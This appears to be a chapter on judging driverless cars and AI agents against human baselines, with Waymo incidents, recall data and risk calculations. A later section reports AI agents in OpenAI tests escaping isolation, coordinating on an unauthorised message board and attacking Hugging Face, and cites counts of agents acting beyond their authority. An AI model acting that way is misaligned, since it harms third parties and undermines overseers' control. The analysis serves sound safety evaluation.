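Favarò and colleagues describe the most detailed published procedure for accepting a driverless system on several grounds at once. Its twelve criteria fall roughly into these groups.

| Subject | What reviewers examine |
|---|---|
| Hazards, requirements and cybersecurity | Whether teams have analysed foreseeable faults, tested each requirement and dealt with weak points that an attacker could use |
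| Conflicts that other road users start | Crashes and injuries in simulation, compared with a reference driver model |
| Predicted collisions | Collisions per million miles by severity, compared with a human crash benchmark |
| Everyday conduct | Traffic rules, bad stops, delays to others and behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists |
| Severe and unknown risks | Coverage of scenarios that could cause serious injury, and how fast new ones appear |
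| Known problems and monitoring | Whether teams have resolved bugs and open risks, and whether they can suspend the service |

Two criteria use a human benchmark directly. The assessment of behaviour near pedestrians and cyclists draws on results from both, so human comparison plays a smaller part there too. For predicted collisions, reviewers compare the new release with earlier ones as well as with people, so a release could be better than human drivers and still raise concern because it is worse than the software it would replace. Traffic rules and bad stops have their own targets, and several criteria concern only whether staff have done a job properly.

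Waymo's procedure can catch some problems that a human pass bar would miss. When engineers find a bug, they assess the worst harm it could plausibly cause instead of the average. Waymo also considers the rate at which new dangerous scenarios appear, which resembles a Good–Turing estimate, though Waymo judges it qualitatively. However, Waymo prioritises improvements in dangerous scenarios partly by how common the scenarios are, which could leave the rarest until last.

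The owner of each method writes a report, a committee of senior staff makes a recommendation, and the Safety Board decides without a formula for combining the results. Favarò and colleagues say that the risks cannot currently all be added into one number, and that a single event has sometimes been enough to block a release. They publish no targets, so an outsider can check whether the list is sensible but not whether a given release met the targets.

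Using several criteria helps only to the extent that they fail for different reasons. If three independent checks each miss a dangerous fault 10% of the time, all three will miss it once in 1,000 cases. But if they all rely on a simulator that leaves out a situation, they will all miss a fault that appears only in that situation. Several of Waymo's criteria draw on simulation and on the same driving records, although monitoring on the road and the engineers' analysis of hazards are partly separate. An independent team writes the safety case and another reviewer checks it, but both work for Waymo.

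### Release in stages

Kalra and Paddock doubted that any method could establish the safety of driverless cars before the public used them. They proposed pilot studies, with liability shared between companies, government, insurers and consumers, and regulation that changes on a planned schedule as evidence comes in. Waymo's phased rollouts and mileage caps follow a similar logic, though the company sets them itself. Waymo also divides the permitted mileage between cities, because conditions that are nominally in scope, such as rain, may be much more severe in one city than another.

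A cap on miles driven limits harm even when nobody knows the true risk. If a faulty update made a fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers, a cap of one million miles would keep the expected number of deaths to about 0.12. But the chance that a death would reveal the fault within those miles would be only 11%. To raise that chance to 95%, the fleet would have to drive 25 million miles, and about three people would die on average.

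A staged release therefore protects people only if the company can recognise the fault from something less serious, such as a near miss or a car that stops for no reason. Monitoring staff need to notice that something is wrong, even if they haven't listed the situation beforehand. KataGo gave almost no such warning, because it usually predicted a high chance of winning until just before it lost.

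## Incidents that test the comparison with a human

Once a system is in use, much of the evidence about it comes from individual incidents. A single incident can refute a general claim, as one crash refutes the claim that a car always stops in time. It can also reveal something the tests left out, such as how a whole fleet behaves when traffic lights fail across a city. But it cannot establish a rate. If a fleet has exactly one crash of some kind over a known distance, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number over that distance runs from 0.03 to 5.6. Even this interval assumes that the analyst chose the distance and the kind of crash beforehand, whereas people usually examine an incident because it happened. Incidents are therefore more useful for finding what a comparison with people leaves out than for deciding who is safer.

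### A child hit near a school

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, a Waymo car with nobody in it hit a nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California. The car had just dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school and turned into the next street. The fullest official account is NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), which draws on video from the school and the car. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one, went round its front and crossed quickly between it and the SUV ahead. The Waymo car, which was travelling at 17 mph, braked, hit her near its front right headlight and stopped almost immediately. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

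The speed limit at that point was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended only about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier. A car could leave that zone at 15 mph and gently accelerate to 17, so these figures do not show that Waymo's car broke the lower limit. NHTSA opened an investigation five days after the crash. In *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), the agency notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby, and asks whether the car "exercised appropriate caution".

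Waymo defended itself by comparing its car with a human driver. According to *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. In the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, Koopman objects that this comparison starts too late. He argues that a child appearing between vehicles is ordinary at school drop-off, and that a careful and competent driver would have adjusted to the cars and children before any child stepped out. In Axios' *Robot vs. human*, he also pointed out that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.

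Koopman is right that quick reactions are only part of careful driving. He contrasts the careful driver with a robot that drives at the posted limit until a collision is imminent, but the NTSB later reported that the car was 8 mph below the limit. That could have been caution, or the car could still have been accelerating after its turn. Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release its video, which might help show which explanation is right.

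Waymo's post does not include the distances, reaction times or braking rates behind the 14 mph figure. Peer review of a model does not check the values later entered for a particular crash. The NTSB's preliminary account, released in March 2026, gives neither an impact speed nor a probable cause. The public copy of Waymo's reply to NHTSA contains the regulator's questions, including a request for any simulations, but not Waymo's answers.

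### A dispute about a few miles per hour

A short calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. A driver travelling at speed $v$ sees a child at distance $d$, takes a time $\tau$ to start braking, and then slows at a constant rate $a$. The car covers $v\tau$ before the brakes act, so it has $d - v\tau$ left in which to slow down. It hits the child at

$$v_{\text{impact}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(d - v\tau)}$$

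and stops in time if the expression under the root is zero or less. The table uses invented values of 10 metres for $d$ and 7 m/s² for $a$.

| Approach speed | Delay before braking | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 7.6 m/s (17 mph) | 1 second | Hits the child at 4.9 m/s (11 mph) |
| 7.6 m/s (17 mph) | 0.5 seconds | Stops 2.1 m short |
| 5 m/s (11 mph) | 1 second | Stops 3.2 m short |

Either a shorter delay or a slower approach prevents the crash. Waymo's comparison changes only the delay, while Koopman's argument is about the approach speed, as was the earlier example of the parked van.

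The same formula, applied to Waymo's two figures, gives a rough estimate of when the modelled driver would have started braking. If the car and the modelled driver both brake at 7 m/s², slowing from 17 mph to 6 takes 3.6 metres, and slowing to 14 takes 1.3 metres. A car at 17 mph covers the 2.3-metre difference in about 0.3 seconds, so the modelled driver would have started braking only that much later than Waymo's car.

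If we also assume that Waymo's car took half a second to start braking, the modelled driver would have taken 0.8 seconds. We can then work out how fast that driver would have hit the girl if they had approached more slowly.

| Modelled driver's approach speed | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| 17 mph | 14 mph |
| 15 mph | 9 mph |
| 13 mph | Stops in time |

On these assumptions, a person who passed the queue at 15 mph would have hit the girl harder than Waymo says its car did, and a person who passed at 13 mph would not have hit her at all. (If Waymo's car took 0.2 or 0.8 seconds to brake instead, the highest speed at which the person could stop in time would be between 12.7 and 14 mph.) The comparison therefore depends on whether a careful driver would have been going 13, 15 or 17 mph, and neither Waymo nor Koopman has published evidence about that speed. Researchers could collect some by asking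 driving examiners to drive past the school at drop-off time and recording their speeds.

Koopman also argues that the public won't be persuaded that a system is "better than a human driver" unless that holds for each individual crash. He may well be right about the public, but this would be too strict as an acceptance criterion, because even a system far safer than people will sometimes have a crash that a careful person would have avoided. After each crash, the company would do better to ask whether the same thing is likely to happen again, which doesn't require deciding whether a person would have done better.

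### Stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stay stopped for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too early after stopping for such buses. Waymo explained in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. A software update that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted other road users' behavior. After the update, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and moved off.

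Waymo's monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Engineers identified the fault in October, and the company installed a fix in every car between 5 and 17 November. By then Waymo's cars had received 12 citations related to the fault. None had hit anybody, but the school district in Austin wrote that one car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road (Michigan Public, 2025). The district had documented 19 illegal passings and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the streets when children were getting on and off buses. An NHTSA official followed up on that request in an email to the company, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025).

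On 2 December Waymo's Safety Board reviewed the fault, along with figures on how often human drivers illegally pass school buses, and decided on a recall. The recall report does not include those figures or say how much they influenced the decision. Waymo's chief safety officer told The Robot Report that the company's cars had twelve times fewer crashes injuring pedestrians than human drivers, but that its behaviour "should be better". Waymo recalled the software despite this favourable comparison. An acceptance test based on the human rate of pedestrian injuries would not have caught this fault, because no pedestrian was injured.

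Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, as an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026 showed. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus with its lights flashing and its stop arms out. Four other vehicles drove past. The Waymo car asked a remote worker in Michigan whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the worker wrongly answered "No". The car, which had stayed stopped until then, passed the bus, and the vehicle behind it followed. Five of the six vehicles that broke the law were ordinary passenger vehicles. The worker's mistake still counts against Waymo's service, because remote workers are part of it.

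Koopman quotes Waymo as confident that its cars do better than human drivers around school buses, and replies that the available data suggest they may be ten times worse. Cameras on the buses photograph vehicles that fail to stop, so a school district could count violations by Waymo's cars and by other vehicles. To compare their rates, it would also need to know how many vehicles of each kind met a stopped bus. Suppose the cameras recorded 2,000 violations, 19 of them by Waymo cars. If Waymo cars made up 0.1% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus, they would have passed illegally almost ten times as often as the others. If they made up 2%, they would have done so about half as often.

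On 9 November 2026 NHTSA began reviewing whether Waymo's fix was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after the company said every car had it. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* also quotes Waymo as saying it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run.

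### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop. When a car's system is uncertain, it may request confirmation from a remote worker that the car can go, and the car waits for the answer.

Waymo (2026) described what happened next in a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area, with no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm requests rose far above normal, replies slowed down, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at 5:55 pm. Its cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and over 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

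The county transportation authority, SFCTA, reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis. This is probably the number of stops rather than individual cars, since Waymo had only about half that many cars in the area. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times, that an ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and that cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency line 31 times, and in at least one case emergency staff spent 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. The city acknowledges that its records are incomplete.

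Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) attributes most of the gridlock to the outage itself and notes that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. That is good evidence that a single car can usually handle a dark signal, and a car would probably have passed a test that compared it with one person at one dark intersection. A comparison of crash rates would not have revealed the problem either, as none of these accounts mentions a collision.

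The weak point was the queue for remote help. A hypothetical remote team that can answer 100 requests a minute would keep up with 90. At 120, the backlog would grow by 20 requests a minute, reaching 600 after half an hour, and a new request would then wait six minutes. A company might see no sign of this problem in small outages, and Waymo writes that its confirmation procedure had worked well in those. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stalling was a failure of operational management, not of the cars' software.

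Human drivers have no such queue because they decide for themselves at a dark traffic signal. The closest human comparison would be a taxi firm whose drivers had to radio the office for permission to cross. No human crash benchmark or reference driver model represents such a firm. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power.

In *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, Koopman suggested to Yoshida a different kind of check, a full dress rehearsal of a disaster in San Francisco. American airports must hold a full-scale emergency exercise every three years, partly because a rehearsal exposes assumptions nobody knew they had made, such as that they had the right phone number for a hospital. A city could require a robotaxi fleet to get through such an exercise without blocking an ambulance, which would be an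 acceptance criterion without a human baseline.

### One fault in every car

Koopman also argues in the same article that human drivers react differently from one another, while cars with the same software react alike. When the software isn't ready for a situation, the whole fleet can have what engineers call a common cause failure. Waymo estimated that all 3,067 cars in the school bus recall had the fault, so any of them could have passed a bus in the wrong circumstances, though this doesn't mean that all of them did.

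Waymo had other recalls like the school bus recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that in May 2026 Waymo told the regulator its cars might slow down for a flooded lane on faster roads but not stop. A month later, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars because they might enter and drive through freeway construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). NHTSA's record again lists the share of cars with the defect as 100%.

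Koopman gives the example of a fleet of 1,000 cars that get an emergency right 98% of the time. On average 20 cars go wrong, but the average conceals how the failures are distributed. If $n$ cars each fail with probability $p$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between any two of them, the standard deviation of the number of failures is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)\,\big[1 + (n-1)\rho\big]}$$

| Correlation between cars | Average number that fail | Standard deviation |
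|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 20 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 20 | 44 |
| 1 (all alike) | 20 | 140 |

If the cars fail independently, more than 35 would very rarely fail in one emergency. If their failures have a correlation of 1, all 1,000 fail in 2% of emergencies and none fail in the rest. Both fleets average 20 failures per emergency, so a pass bar that compares only the average number of failures with a human baseline treats them as equal. They are equal only if 1,000 failures on one day do the same harm as 20 failures on each of 50 days. Traffic can usually get round 20 stalled cars, but 1,000 could cut off whole districts from the fire service.

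Many human drivers can fail for the same reason, such as black ice, a confusing junction or drinking on public holidays. One of Yoshida's readers recalls two snowstorms in which drivers abandoned their vehicles on interstate highways. The five vehicles that passed the bus in Austin also suggest a shared bad habit. But drivers differ in skill, caution and experience, so even in a snowstorm some turn back early. No change in human driving gives thousands of drivers the same new fault within a few weeks.

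A written procedure is a closer counterpart to an agent deployed in many copies. If a hospital gives all its nurses a dosing chart with a misprint, many of them may make the same mistake on the same day. Some would probably notice that the dose looked wrong, which would protect other patients. Copies of one discharge agent would be less likely to disagree, so a hospital that replaced its nurses with them would lose some of that protection, even if the agent made fewer errors on average.

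Shared software also makes repairs faster. Waymo updated all 3,067 cars in 12 days, and no safety campaign could change the habits of 3,000 human drivers in that time. But an incomplete repair leaves the remaining fault in every car, as the later school bus incidents show.

### Software agents that exceeded their authority

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. According to OpenAI's technical report, the tests measured the agents' ability to carry out cyberattacks and ran in an environment meant to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. The agents got past the controls, attacked part of OpenAI's research infrastructure and then attacked Hugging Face. Much of the activity came from an unreleased research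 model, and the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. OpenAI describes the attack as an unintended by-product of the models' attempts to solve the tests.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Two METR staff members and a contractor from the nonprofit Redwood Research wrote the report. About 1,200 agents used the board and some 700 joined the attack, according to a summary in Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*.

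A human baseline for task success would not have caught this attack. It would have compared how many cyber tasks the agents and human experts solved, and the agents were trying to raise their own count. Outscoring the experts would have been a reason for tighter containment. The attack was unacceptable because Hugging Face had not agreed to it, however many human testers would have done the same.

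Nor can the 700 out of 1,200 agents serve as a failure rate of 58%. The agents were exchanging messages, so one agent's decision affected the others. The formula for a fleet's failures also gives the number of independent trials that $n$ correlated ones are worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between agents is 0.5, which is only a guess, 1,200 agents provide as much evidence as two independent trials, so the incident is closer to a single event than to 1,200 tests. It also provides little evidence about how often OpenAI's customers are at risk, since the company maintains that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the behaviour as unsafe.

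There were warning signs before the attack. OpenAI reports that its agents had used an internal system to communicate with one another in May and had caused an outage there in early July. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited outside investigators to the week of the attack, although the activity had gone on for two months. The investigators also used AI models to help analyse what had happened, and METR's chief scientist said that the agents' reasoning often swayed these models.

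Designed tests, unlike incidents, can give a rate of unsanctioned actions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reportedly recorded 19 such actions in 122 runs. If each action came from a different run and the runs were independent, the rate is about 16%, with a 95% interval from 10% to 23%. A human baseline for task success would not reveal these actions, because a run can succeed and still include a forbidden step. A baseline for how often humans take forbidden steps might, but none of the studies of human attempts described earlier reports one.

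In September 2026 Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. At least as the press described it, the decision did not depend on a comparison with humans. The requirement limits what the model may do, like the rule that the hospital's discharge agent may never sign a discharge order, so a model that outperformed every human expert could still fail it.

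### People cause such harm too

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that people also hit children near schools, drive past school buses, block ambulances and break into companies' computers. Axios concludes that people have so far held robots to a higher standard than themselves.

The response to the Santa Monica crash supports this. Two federal agencies opened investigations into a collision that left a child with minor injuries. They would very probably not have done so if a parent in the queue had hit her at 6 mph. Counting investigations or news stories would therefore badly distort a comparison between robotaxis and human drivers. The crash rates described earlier are much better evidence of which causes more harm.

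Some of the extra attention is reasonable, though. When a Waymo car drives past a stopped school bus, it may reveal a fault in 3,000 cars rather than a problem with one driver, and the company can repair that fault before it hurts anybody. Such a case is worth investigating carefully even if people pass buses more often, because the investigation can prevent much more harm. This is also a good reason for a company to recall software that is already safer than people overall.

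Uneven attention may hide incidents involving software agents instead of magnifying them. Suhas Subramanyam, a member of Congress, told the Indian Express that he believed the Hugging Face attack was unprecedented but could not be sure, because companies report such incidents voluntarily. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR had already documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how much work the agents did in the same period, and there is no comparable count of employees who exceeded their permissions.

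Human staff might therefore be just as bad, but no one has tested this. METR wants AI companies to log these incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the worst ones or review the companies' investigations. If the companies also published how many tasks their agents had attempted, outsiders could at least see whether the incident rate was falling from one model to the next.
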